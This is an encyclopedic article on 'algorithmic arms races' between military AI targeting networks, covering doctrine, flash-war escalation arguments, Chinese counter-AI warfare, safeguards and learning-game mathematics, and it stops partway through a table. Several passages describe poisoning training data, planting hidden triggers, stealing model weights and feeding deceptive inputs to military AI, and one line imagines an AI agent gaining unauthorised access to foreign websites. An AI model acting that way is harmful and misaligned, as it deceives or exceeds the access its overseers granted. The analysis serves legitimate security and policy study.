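# Algorithmic Arms Races Between Military AI Networks

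## What it means for military AI networks to adapt to each other

An algorithmic arms race between militaries is a contest in which two armed forces use machine learning to find targets, jam signals and direct weapons, and each keeps changing its software and tactics in response to the other. Machine learning programs learn their behaviour from example data, whereas older software followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. The subject belongs partly to military history, because radar and jammer crews have been countering each other since the Second World War, and partly to computer science and game theory, which study how two programs behave when they learn against each other. It is still unclear whether such a contest produces outcomes that nobody can forecast, or equipment that works well until the enemy changes something and then abruptly fails.

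Militaries usually adapt a whole sensing-and-strike network rather than a single weapon. Such a network links the sensors, software, commanders and weapons with which a military finds and attacks targets. A prominent example is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and Palantir developed. According to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026), it combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts. Mutual adaptation occurs when two such networks face each other and each side changes its methods in response to the other's changes.

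### One target, from camera to warhead

Suppose a gun crew parks a howitzer at the edge of a wood and an enemy drone passes overhead. Five things have to go right for the enemy to hit the howitzer, and the crew's side can interfere with each of them.

The drone needs a usable picture from its camera. The gun crew can drape netting over the barrel or set up a wooden decoy two fields away, and specialists behind them can attack the sensor itself. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026), a study for the Atlantic Council think tank and NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, lists optical illusions and spoofed signals among the ways to blind or mislead the sensor.

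Recognition software then compares the picture with patterns learned from thousands of labelled images and assigns it a label, such as "howitzer", and a level of confidence. Netting and decoys can also work at this stage if they alter the picture enough that it no longer fits those patterns. An enemy with more time can tamper with the training images months earlier, mislabelling some or planting a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Kunertova also describes theft of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. The thief can then test camouflage on a copy of the model before risking a real gun.

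The label and its coordinates travel over a data link to a headquarters. Such links are a traditional target of electronic warfare, which means jamming, deceiving or locating an enemy's radio and radar, and protecting one's own. An enemy can jam the link, and saboteurs can cut the undersea cables or disable the satellites that carry traffic farther from the front.

By the time a commander decides whether to fire, software has sorted the incoming data and ranked the options. As Annett and Giordano (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the commander therefore works with the software's priorities and never sees the raw situation. An enemy can exploit this by flooding the system with reports that fit no pattern, or can bypass the software by sending the staff a well-made phishing message. Militaries sometimes also feed their own systems false information.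 According to *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи*, UNIAN's Ukrainian-language summary of Lim's (2026) *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim argues that Chinese officers who fear a political purge may inflate their readiness reports, which the AI system then processes as fact.

The last link is the weapon, perhaps a small attack drone that a pilot steers by radio. A jammer near the howitzer can block the radio signal or the satellite navigation signal. The attacker can respond by putting the guidance on board. A camera and a small processor match the ground below against stored satellite images, and image recognition guides the final dive. Jamming then has little effect, but the howitzer's netting matters more, because the drone now has to recognise the gun without a pilot's help. Fixing one link tends to move the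 contest to another, which is one reason why testing a single component poorly predicts how a whole network will perform.

The experts whom Kunertova interviewed and brought together at a Washington workshop thought the most likely attacks were blinding reconnaissance sensors, feeding algorithms confusing data, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. They rated people as the most vulnerable part of a military AI system, followed by data and algorithms, with computing hardware the least vulnerable. These are informed opinions about future attacks and are not based on a count of actual ones.

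### Seconds, weeks and years

Adaptation can happen inside a single engagement. When a jammer transmits on the frequency of a drone's control link, the radio hops to another frequency and the jammer follows. Machines handle this exchange because it is too fast for human operators. Kunertova notes that signal-processing algorithms can suggest waveforms to counter a hostile signal in real time. However, a radio that steps through a preset list of frequencies changes its behaviour without learning. A learner here means a program that changes its behaviour in response to results or data, so that earlier encounters affect how it handles later ones.

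Between engagements, adaptation means changing the system. Somebody recovers drone footage or a wreck and works out why an attack failed. Engineers then label new images, retrain the recognition model, test it and send it to units in the field. The update cycle is the time from meeting a new enemy method to fielding a changed system across the force. Computers run the training, and people do nearly everything else, including noticing the problem, choosing the data and approving the release. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article for the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) reports that engineers at ZALA, the Russian maker of the Lancet attack drone, respond to operators' complaints within weeks. He also reports that Ukraine's state programme Brave1 brings commercial drones, vision software and jamming equipment into combat in about the same time. Ruzic is arguing for faster American procurement,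 and his evidence on Russia relies on Russian claims, so he may overstate the contrast.

The slowest adaptation takes years and is done entirely by people. It covers doctrine, organisation and procurement, and Ruzic says a typical Western defence programme takes five to ten years from concept to deployment. Slow adaptation can target an opponent's habits. Ruzic describes two articles from 2023 and 2025 in the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), in which Wang Ronghui set out "dissipative warfare", a doctrine of keeping an enemy's military, political and economic systems in growing disorder. Ruzic thinks Wang wants to exploit the delay that human review and certification add to Western decisions. *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy to enable drone tech* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a similar complaint from Colonel Michael Penn, who commands a new US drone task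 force and whose stated aim is "adaptation dominance". He says US forces do not outpace the enemy in adapting new technology.

Today, AI systems that each update automatically against the other meet at most in narrow electronic exchanges that last seconds. Over weeks and years, organisations do the learning, with machine learning as one of their tools. This limits how far results from experiments on pairs of programs apply to war, because those experiments usually have no engineer who can notice something odd and stop the process.

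### Brittleness, and three ways to be unpredictable

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use, as when a vehicle-recognition model trained on desert footage is used in a snowy forest. Kunertova expects the problem to be common in war because military models mostly train on synthetic data or on data from earlier conflicts, which may not match the present one. The shift can happen by accident, as with weather, but an enemy can also cause it deliberately and keep trying until something works.

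A system is brittle if it performs well in familiar conditions but fails sharply when conditions or the opponent change. Suppose a model finds 95 of 100 howitzers in ordinary imagery but only 30 once crews adopt a new netting pattern, while a human analyst drops from 85 to 75. The model would look better than the analyst in every test that left out the new netting. Distribution shift, here the change in netting, causes the drop, but brittleness is a property of the system. A system can face a large shift without being brittle if its performance declines gradually or if it flags its own uncertainty.

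"Unpredictable" covers at least three different situations, and they call for different remedies.

- **Secrecy.** An air-defence officer does not know whether the incoming drones navigate by satellite or by camera, and so cannot say whether jamming will stop them. A captured drone would settle it. Militaries cultivate this kind of unpredictability on purpose: Kunertova recommends that NATO keep its sensitive AI systems opaque to adversaries as a form of deterrence.
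- **Complexity.** A network has so many interacting parts that even its owners, with full access, cannot work out what it will do. A target vanishes from the screen, and the staff cannot tell whether the enemy spoofed a sensor or two data feeds merged badly. Kunertova warns that operators will often struggle to distinguish interference from malfunction. More testing helps, up to a point.
- **Sensitivity to small differences.** Here the observer may know the rule exactly and still fail. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. Start one run at 0.300000 and another at 0.300001. The gap roughly doubles at each step on average, and after about twenty steps the two runs have nothing to do with each other. Better measurement buys only a few more steps of forecast.

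Commentators often cite one of these as evidence for another. But an analyst cannot tell from China's concealment of its software whether that software would interact chaotically with American software.

### Whether there is an "AI arms race"

In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that military development of AI weapons would make a global arms race "virtually inevitable". Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, replied that no such race existed. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which limits the term to rival states of roughly comparable strength whose military spending grows at abnormal rates because of the rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25. Scharre conceded that the United States and China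 might qualify as rivals, but the spending did not meet the definition. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon's 2020 budget included about $5 billion for AI research and development, roughly 0.7 per cent of the total.

That figure is six years old, and Scharre limited the claim to "at present", so the spending test might give a different result now. American officials have adopted the phrase anyway. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote of "the AI arms race" and told his staff to "weaponize learning speed".

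Scharre's main argument concerns budgets, whereas Hegseth's memorandum concerns how fast the department adopts and replaces software. One of its orders is to have the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. This is a race in adoption, because the deadline depends on when a vendor releases a model, regardless of what the enemy does. The memorandum also asks for something closer to mutual adaptation, with feedback from operators within days and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt".

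A military can lead its rivals in spending or adoption and still adapt badly. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones after its latest competition. If an enemy learned to jam a radio that most of them shared, the size of the order would help little. Conversely, some poor forces adapt well, changing their tactics every month on a flat budget.

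Scharre did accept the term "arms race" in its biological sense, in which predator and prey evolve in response to each other, often without either gaining a lasting advantage. Prey may evolve better camouflage, for example, while predators evolve better eyesight. He thought military competition in speed could follow the same pattern and leave both sides worse off. The biological sense is the one that fits two networks adapting to each other, and it implies nothing about budgets.

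### What the four main militaries have by late 2026

The United States has the most visible network. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that Maven's users had doubled since January to more than 100,000, and that the Pentagon's chief AI officer credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Those numbers measure output, not errors or how Iranian forces changed their behaviour in response. The January strategy set up seven lead projects, including Swarm Forge, for finding new ways to fight "with and against AI-enabled capabilities", and Ender's Foundry, for simulation. Outsiders may find it harder to follow the results of these projects. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported in November that the responsible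 office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, had removed most of its leadership from its website and that spokespeople would not confirm who runs Maven. More is known about China's plans than about its equipment. In July Xi Jinping told the PLA to make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an "intelligent military system", as ThePrint reported from the state news agency. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 for AI in command, sensing and targeting. These show what the PLA wanted to buy, but not what it received. Articles in the PLA's newspaper affirming that commanders keep the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, according to Lim's count as reported by UNIAN.

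Russia and Ukraine have fielded less elaborate systems but used them far more against an opponent who fights back. Ruzic cites open-source trackers that recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024, and a Russian claim that 77.7 per cent hit their targets. An export version of the reconnaissance drone that works with the Lancet now has software to detect and track targets automatically. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, July 31, 2026* (2026), the Russian navy began forming regiments of unmanned systems in July 2026, and the PLA is studying Rubikon, Russia's centre for drone operations and development. On the Ukrainian side, Ruzic reports that Bumblebee drones, which steer themselves in the last stage of an attack, had flown more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025. The software company Swarmer (2026) reports over 100,000 combat missions in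 Ukraine since April 2024, but this vendor figure doesn't show how much of each mission the software flew.

### Three claims to test

People who worry about this contest usually make three claims together, and each needs its own evidence. One is that mutual adaptation is hard to forecast. To support this claim, a study has to show that forecasts fail and identify whether the cause is secrecy, complexity or sensitivity to small changes, because good intelligence would overcome secrecy but wouldn't reduce sensitivity.

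Another claim is that mutual adaptation produces systems that fail suddenly, which is usually attributed to haste. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. Hegseth's strategy puts similar pressure on AI programmes. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he named test and evaluation among the processes whose "blockers" the department must remove. Alignment here is the match between what a system does and what its users intend. Such pressure is a reason to expect brittleness, but showing it requires measuring the same system before and after an opponent changes. Constant contact with a clever enemy may instead make equipment sturdier.

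The most serious claim is that automated systems on both sides could react to each other and escalate before people can intervene. Some strategists call this a flash war, after flash crashes, the sudden market falls that trading programs have amplified. The risk depends on how much of the network runs without a person. As long as a commander must approve each strike and has time to think about it, two networks can adapt to each other very quickly without starting or widening a war on their own.

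## Strategists' arguments for and against instability

Nobody has seen two fully automated sensing-and-strike networks fight each other, so strategists have to reason about flash war from assumptions. Some expect runaway escalation, while others expect stalemate, confusion or a more stable peace. Much of the disagreement is about how an opponent will respond.

### Runaway interaction

Scharre argues in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, that militaries will probably automate any task in which a split second decides who survives, because machines react faster than people. If this works, rivals may have to do the same. Over decades, commanders would hand over more and more decisions, until the fighting moved too fast for them to follow. Leaders could still choose to start a war, but they might be unable to limit or stop it. Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College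 has called this point a "singularity", and the retired US general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain call such fighting "hyperwar". Scharre thinks hyperwar is unlikely in the near or medium term.

A flash war could come sooner, because it requires only two automated systems in the same place. The German physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer made this case in 2017, and it runs roughly as follows:

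1. Each side keeps its control software secret, so nobody can test the two systems against each other in peacetime.
2. The systems therefore meet for the first time in a crisis.
3. Each responds to the other's moves faster than people can intervene.
4. So a malfunction or a misread movement could lead to serious fighting before either government has understood what happened.

The usual comparison is with the flash crash in US share prices in May 2010.

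Escalation depends on how strongly each side replies, however, and not only on speed and secrecy. Suppose two patrols of armed drone boats meet in a strait and one boat fires a single shot by mistake. If each side's software answers every shot with 1.5 shots on average, the tenth reply will average about 58 shots. If the average is 0.5, the exchange will usually end after a reply or two. One restrained side can be enough to prevent escalation. If one patrol answers each shot with an average of two and the other with an average of 0.4, every round trip multiplies the expected fire by 0.8 and the exchange dies out. Reaction time determines whether ten replies take ten minutes or ten seconds, and so whether anyone can step in.

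The argument therefore depends most on the premise, which Scharre leaves unstated in *Hyperwar*, that automated replies will on average match or exceed the provocation. That may be true, since a navy that expects to lose its whole patrol to a first salvo has a motive to program a heavy reply. But people program the reply in advance, with plenty of time to think, and could choose a lighter one.

Two programs with fixed rules could escalate in the same way, but the danger is harder to rule out when the systems adapt to each other. Even if spies stole the enemy's code and engineers tested the two systems together, the results would hold only until one side updated its system.

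An older dispute supports the claim that rivals cannot test such systems properly in advance. In the 1980s the Reagan administration planned an automated shield against ballistic missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels. Lindsay reviews his reasons in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. The software would have had to tell warheads from decoys when nobody knew beforehand what either would look like, and the enemy could have changed some of their characteristics on the day of battle. Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors". He added that military software becomes reliable because programmers repair it in the field, and a missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs. His argument is a good reason to expect an untested system to fail but a weaker reason to expect escalation, because the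 system may just as well fail by not firing.

### Faster learning as a lasting advantage

Other strategists focus on what happens between battles. In *The Quick and the Dead*, a March 2026 Hudson Institute report, Clark, Crone and Patt argue that a force that adapts faster can decisively defeat one with better weapons. They reason that because cloud computing, AI and cheap sensors are available almost everywhere, the advantage from any one weapon lasts only until the enemy finds a countermeasure. They think a lasting advantage can come from the ability to field the next change before the enemy has dealt with the previous one. They compare this with railways, which every major power had by the late nineteenth century but only Prussia organised properly for war.

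Their name for the method is "Adaptation in Contact", and it works as a closed loop:

1. Fighting and technical intelligence supply data, such as a recording of a new jamming signal.
2. Engineers use the data to change tactics, software or equipment.
3. The force receives the changes, once somebody has validated them, before the enemy can react. It then goes back into contact and produces new data.

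Clark and colleagues see an early form of this in Ukraine's naval drones. Teams of operators and engineers used telemetry from each engagement to revise the drones' hulls, payloads and autonomy, and a small force kept Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of open water. They think American institutions slow this process between those who fight and those who buy equipment, between operations and intelligence, and through budgets that depend on predicting needs years ahead. They recommend data pipelines from the front to engineers, simulations for testing changes, and secure channels that can deliver updates within hours.

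The executive summary describes the main claim as "demonstrated analytically" but does not state whether the opponent in the analysis also learns. Suppose it does, that every new method works until the enemy fields a countermeasure, and that each side starts work on a reply as soon as it meets the other's latest method. If side A needs two weeks and side B needs six, A's methods each work for six weeks and B's for two, so A is ahead three quarters of the time. If B cuts its update cycle to two weeks, each side is ahead half the time, no matter how fast both have become. The argument therefore depends on the gap in speed persisting.

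In *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, an interview on the electronic warfare podcast From the Crows Nest, Clark said that Ukraine at first adapted faster than Russia, but that Russia then began to adapt too and can now keep up with some of the problems Ukraine sets it. He gave this as part of the reason for the stalemate. He thought a war over Taiwan could become the same kind of long slog, and pointed out that Iran had kept the Strait of Hormuz closed through weeks of American strikes. So when both sides learn, Clark expects long, indecisive wars, which are close to the opposite of a flash war. Ukraine is a weak test of Clark and his co-authors' theory, though, because they developed it by studying Ukraine.

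Their peacetime proposals are harder to reconcile with stability. They want the United States to make "calibrated moves", observe how an adversary responds and learn which changes create uncertainty. Clark said on the podcast that the American military should force such interactions and sometimes include feints. He hopes this will undermine China's confidence in plans that assume the United States will fight as it did against Iraq in 1991, and so make an invasion of Taiwan less likely. This could work, but more probing also means more first encounters between unfamiliar systems, which worries Altmann and Sauer. An opponent who notices the experiment can also give a false response.

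The Ukrainian case also shows how complexity makes such a contest hard to predict. Ryan (2025), a retired Australian general who interviewed senior Ukrainian officers, observes that learning and adaptation are under way at the same time on the ground, in the air, at sea, in space, in cyberspace and in the information domain. He thinks this makes the whole hard to understand. Better intelligence from inside one drone unit would do little to make the contest more predictable.

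### Hiding from better sensors

Runaway escalation and fast targeting both depend on machines being able to find targets. In January, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) published a study for RAND, the American research organisation, of four competitions that AI could change, including the one between hiding and finding. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they expect the fog of war to persist and perhaps thicken. They describe "fog of war machines", software that plans deception as other software plans strikes. It would direct swarms of decoys, time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage, generate fake radio traffic and occasionally reveal a real unit to confuse the enemy further.

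Some strategists argue that better AI does not guarantee a transparent battlefield. The side searching must combine reports from many sensors into one picture, and the side hiding can easily add false reports. Sorting true reports from false ones is computationally hard, and no amount of intelligence can recover information that the sensors never collected.

Software that combines data from several sensors must work out which detections belong to the same vehicle. If ten vehicles each appear once on three sensors, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the detections. Adding ten decoys raises that to about 6 followed by 36 zeros. Problems of this kind are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the numbers grow. But this is a result about the worst case. Practical software discards most matches as physically impossible, since a lorry cannot be in two valleys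 at once, and settles for a good answer. NP-hardness therefore means that finders have no guarantee of success, but it doesn't show that they will usually fail.

Edward Geist, one of the RAND team, had already introduced the fog of war machine with Marjory Blumenthal in *Military Deception* (2019). They thought that technologies of misdirection were winning. One of their examples concerns programs that detect fake radio messages or images, which need genuine examples to learn the difference. An enemy can manipulate what the detector learns by adding telltale signs of fakery to its own genuine radio traffic, so that the detector associates those signs with real messages. This takes much less effort than building a better fake.

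The Australian Department of Defence's 2021 paper *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* is more even-handed. AI finds objects in clutter faster and better than people but is easy to fool, so the paper recommends using it for both finding and fooling in the short to medium term. Fooling wins as long as a convincing false target costs less than the means of recognising it, which can change several times in one war. For example, an inflatable decoy of a radar vehicle fools a camera until somebody notices that its engine is never warm, and then its owner has to add heaters.

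Deception can strengthen or weaken stability. An attacker who can't tell missile launchers from decoys has less hope of destroying all the launchers, and a government that expects most of its launchers to survive a surprise attack has less reason to fire first. But a decoy often works by drawing fire, which increases the number of shots in each reply. Deception can also draw fire onto other people. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) raises the case of a force that spoofs its position so that the enemy's software places it where civilians are. The contributor asks at what point the deceiver shares legal responsibility for the deaths.

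### Chinese plans for attacking algorithms

Chinese military writers treat an enemy's AI itself as a target. *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes an exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in which the Blue side appeared to wipe out the Red side's artillery. Much of what Blue hit was decoy guns and imitation signatures that had fooled its sensors and AI-assisted targeting. Firing revealed Blue's positions, and it had lost more than half of its fire units by the time the directors stopped the exercise. The trap worked because Blue responded quickly and predictably to what it detected.

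The PLA calls this "counter-AI warfare". In May 2025 the *PLA Daily* divided it into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, and recommended attacking all three at once. Attacks on data include junk reports, tampered training examples, and coatings or emitters that make one vehicle resemble another on radar, even in its engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weak points, or corrupt the signals that measure its success so that it searches fruitlessly. Attacks on computing power use missiles or cyber strikes against data centres and links, or flood the area with electromagnetic noise until the enemy's processors fall behind.

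The argument is that military AI needs all three resources, that an attacker can spoil any of them with less effort than the owner needs to protect it, and that an army should therefore attack the enemy's AI before relying on its own. The claim about effort is doubtful. PLA analysts advise planners to test how enemy algorithms make decisions, but any weakness an attacker finds must remain open until the attacker uses it. If the defender retrains every few weeks, the attacker has to keep finding new weaknesses.

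Singer and Graham rely on articles and studies in which officers and analysts say what the PLA should do, so their account is better evidence of intentions than of performance. Some training does match these recommendations. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its drills, and pilots had to tell them apart. Chinese companies sell false-signal generators, inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and software that tests AI models against attack.

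Chinese writers also worry about their own military's use of AI. In April 2025 the *PLA Daily* warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify the biases in its training data. It recommended exercises in which officers practise spotting and overruling bad advice from a machine. Lieutenant General He Lei urged in 2024 that people keep authority over life-and-death decisions, which is hard to reconcile with Chen Hanghui's forecast that commanders will have to give up most decisions to machines. Their disagreement resembles the one among American strategists.

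The Hudson proposals and the Chinese plans together suggest a route to escalation that has little to do with machine speed. Clark acknowledges that the infrastructure for fast American adaptation would probably sit in commercial data centres in the United States, and that an enemy would see it as a legitimate target. If learning speed is the main source of advantage, the places where learning happens become worth attacking early. Two sides that both reasoned correctly could therefore extend a war over a Pacific island to Virginia or Oregon.

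### Institutions and human judgement

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, doubts that war will suit AI well enough for any of this to happen quickly. He treats current AI as automated prediction, which uses stored information to fill in what is missing. Prediction is useful only with good data and judgement about which outcomes matter. He and the economist Avi Goldfarb have argued that data and judgement become more valuable as prediction becomes cheaper. Companies get both from stable institutions such as shared standards, enforceable contracts and predictable customers. Both are harder to get in war, because enemies hide data and people on the same side disagree about aims.

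Lindsay discusses eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed for tasks that suit machine learning, including large sets of examples, clear feedback and a relationship between inputs and outputs that does not change rapidly. Mutual adaptation can undermine the last condition. If AI speeds up war, as its advocates expect, it also speeds up the changes that make its training data obsolete. Lindsay thinks the same objection applies to predictions that a drone swarm would easily defeat a company of soldiers, because these predictions assume the soldiers will not change how they fight. He recalls that in the First World War, innovation on both sides produced only stalemate for a long time.

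So he expects militaries to use AI mainly where the problem is stable and well organised, as in logistics, administration and parts of intelligence. The downside would be growing administrative complexity and long, limited conflicts that cause a lot of suffering. The RAND team reaches a similar conclusion about command. They expect local units to keep deciding how to carry out orders, because units and headquarters each know things the other does not, and faster computers don't change that.

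Lindsay wrote when ChatGPT was new, and models have since become much better at the long chains of reasoning that he counted among their weaknesses. This improvement does not help them much against an enemy who conceals or falsifies the evidence. The bigger problem with taking reassurance from his argument is that some government might deploy AI without people around it, even though he shows that it will often perform badly that way. Lindsay himself says that contractors and military services have incentives to oversell AI and undervalue the human work it depends on. His argument supports an expectation of stability only if militaries recognise AI's limits before a crisis exposes them, and Hegseth's instruction to remove "blockers" in testing makes that less certain.

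### Better information in a crisis

There is also an argument that AI could make war less likely. Lindsay notes that many theorists of war regard uncertainty as a major cause, perhaps the main one. War harms both sides, so two governments that agreed about who would win should prefer a deal.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If both believe that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, A expects 50 from war and B expects 30. Both would then prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70. But suppose A believes its chance is 80 per cent and B believes it is 40 per cent. A will accept no less than 70 and B will concede no more than 50, so they cannot agree on a division. Sensors and analysis that brought the two estimates close enough together would make a deal possible again.

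Similarly, a government that can see from hour to hour that the other side's missiles are still in their garages has less reason to panic over a single alarm.

For this to work, both sides have to trust what they see, and the two estimates have to converge. Mutual adaptation makes both harder. Much of a modern army's strength lies in software, which satellites can't count, and an update may make last month's estimate wrong. Each side also has a motive to exaggerate its secret improvements. If the RAND team is right about decoys, or the PLA about poisoned data, a clear picture may be suspicious. Even accurate information can be dangerous when it includes the exact location of the enemy's launchers, since an attacker needs the same data as a worried observer. The argument seems strongest for information that is hard to fake and of little use for targeting, such as advance notice of an exercise.

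### What safeguards could stop

A safeguard against flash war must either slow the exchange enough for a person to intervene or weaken the replies so that the exchange dies out. Most proposals try to do one of these.

The argument for runaway escalation assumes that machines act too quickly for people to intervene. That assumption would fail if people had time to consider and approve every strike, but American policy does not require such approval. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, which allows weapons that select and fire at targets on their own. Missile defences already have fully automatic modes, because an operator can't approve every interception in the seconds available. Even these defences could contribute to escalation if the other side's software records the loss of a drone to one of them as an attack.

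Electronic warfare also discourages militaries from requiring human approval. A military that keeps losing drones to jamming has a strong reason to let them continue without their pilots, even if neither side wants autonomous weapons. Annett and Giordano warned that an officer who does give approval may be agreeing to a list that the software has already ranked.

Stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices fall too fast. A military equivalent would return a weapon system to human control if, for example, it fired more than a set number of shots in a minute. No one can halt two armies at once, as an exchange can halt all its traders. But the drone-boat example shows that one side's halt is enough to end an accidental exchange of fire, because the other side then has no new shots to answer. It is not enough against an enemy who means to attack. An enemy who learned the threshold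 could also send cheap decoys to trigger the halt, then strike during the pause. Commanders would therefore want to keep the threshold secret, but that secrecy would leave the other side with little reassurance.

Limits on where, when and at what an autonomous system may fire restrict its response even when it misjudges the situation. For example, a defensive system that may fire only at missiles within five kilometres of its own ship can't pursue an attacker. This makes such limits more robust against a learning opponent than a rule that requires the system to recognise a false alarm. But they depend on accurate position data, and an enemy can spoof satellite navigation. They also restrict offensive weapons much more than defensive ones, so militaries will probably accept them unevenly.

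The United States and China have been moving slowly towards an incident channel. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly because the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. In November of that year, the two governments nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. This is the most relevant agreement so far because it limits how far an automated exchange could escalate, but it does not cover conventional weapons.

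On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a bilateral dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The announcement gave no starting date, as the Greek news site InfoCom pointed out, and did not specify which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to disclose. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel and expected to compare methods for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in command, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described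 the channel as under development on 12 November.

Experts interviewed for the US broadcaster VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly had civilian accidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country. Both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report such incidents at home, then an agreed threshold for telling each other, and probably technical staff to run the channel. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Even a good channel would be too slow to interrupt a ten-second exchange, but it could help in the following hour, when each government has to decide whether the other acted deliberately. The difficulty is that each would need to believe the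 other's claim that its system had malfunctioned, and a deliberate attacker would make the same claim.

The latest UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a binding agreement. They took place at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which drew on Reuters. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, attributes the failure of an all-night final session to Russia.

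The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

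The Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, but this will be difficult to apply to runaway escalation between rival systems. Inspectors could test a drone boat alone for a year and find nothing surprising, yet its behaviour near a rival's boat would depend on software that they had never seen and that the rival might change the following week. Inspectors could at least check individual boats against limits on where they may go or how many shots they may fire without human approval.

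## Mathematical results on two learners in conflict

Mathematicians can prove what happens when two learners, each following a specified rule, compete in a simple game. With some popular rules the learners never settle, but with others that differ by a single term they do, so the outcome of the same game depends heavily on which rule each side uses.

### A searcher and a hider on two radio bands

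Suppose a hider sends one message each round on radio band A or band B, and a searcher can listen to only one band. The searcher wins one point from the hider if they pick the same band and loses one point to the hider otherwise. Game theorists call this matching pennies. It is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss.

At equilibrium, each side chooses between the two bands at random, using each half the time. If the hider used band A 60 per cent of the time, a searcher who always listened there would gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round on average. When either side splits its choices evenly, the other averages zero whatever it does, so neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

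This describes where the two sides could settle, but not how they would get there. Multiplicative weights is one of the most studied rules for learning a strategy. Each side keeps a running total, for each band, of what it would have earned so far by always using that band. It then picks a band with probability proportional to exp(ε × total), where the step size ε sets how strongly it reacts to experience. If band A's total is ahead by 4 and ε is 0.1, the odds of picking A are exp(0.4) to 1, a probability of about 60 per cent.

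In the standard analysis, each side updates on expected payoffs, as if it could see the other's probabilities. If the hider uses band A with probability y, band A earns the searcher 2y − 1 and band B earns it 1 − 2y, so A's lead over B grows by 4y − 2 for the searcher. If the searcher listens to A with probability x, A's lead for the hider changes by 2 − 4x, because the hider wants to avoid a match.

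This run uses ε = 0.2, with the searcher starting at an even split and the hider slightly off it. These figures, and the others for the two-band example below, were calculated from the rules, not taken from a published experiment.

| Round | Searcher's chance of using A | Hider's chance of using A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 54.0% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 57.6% | 57.7% |
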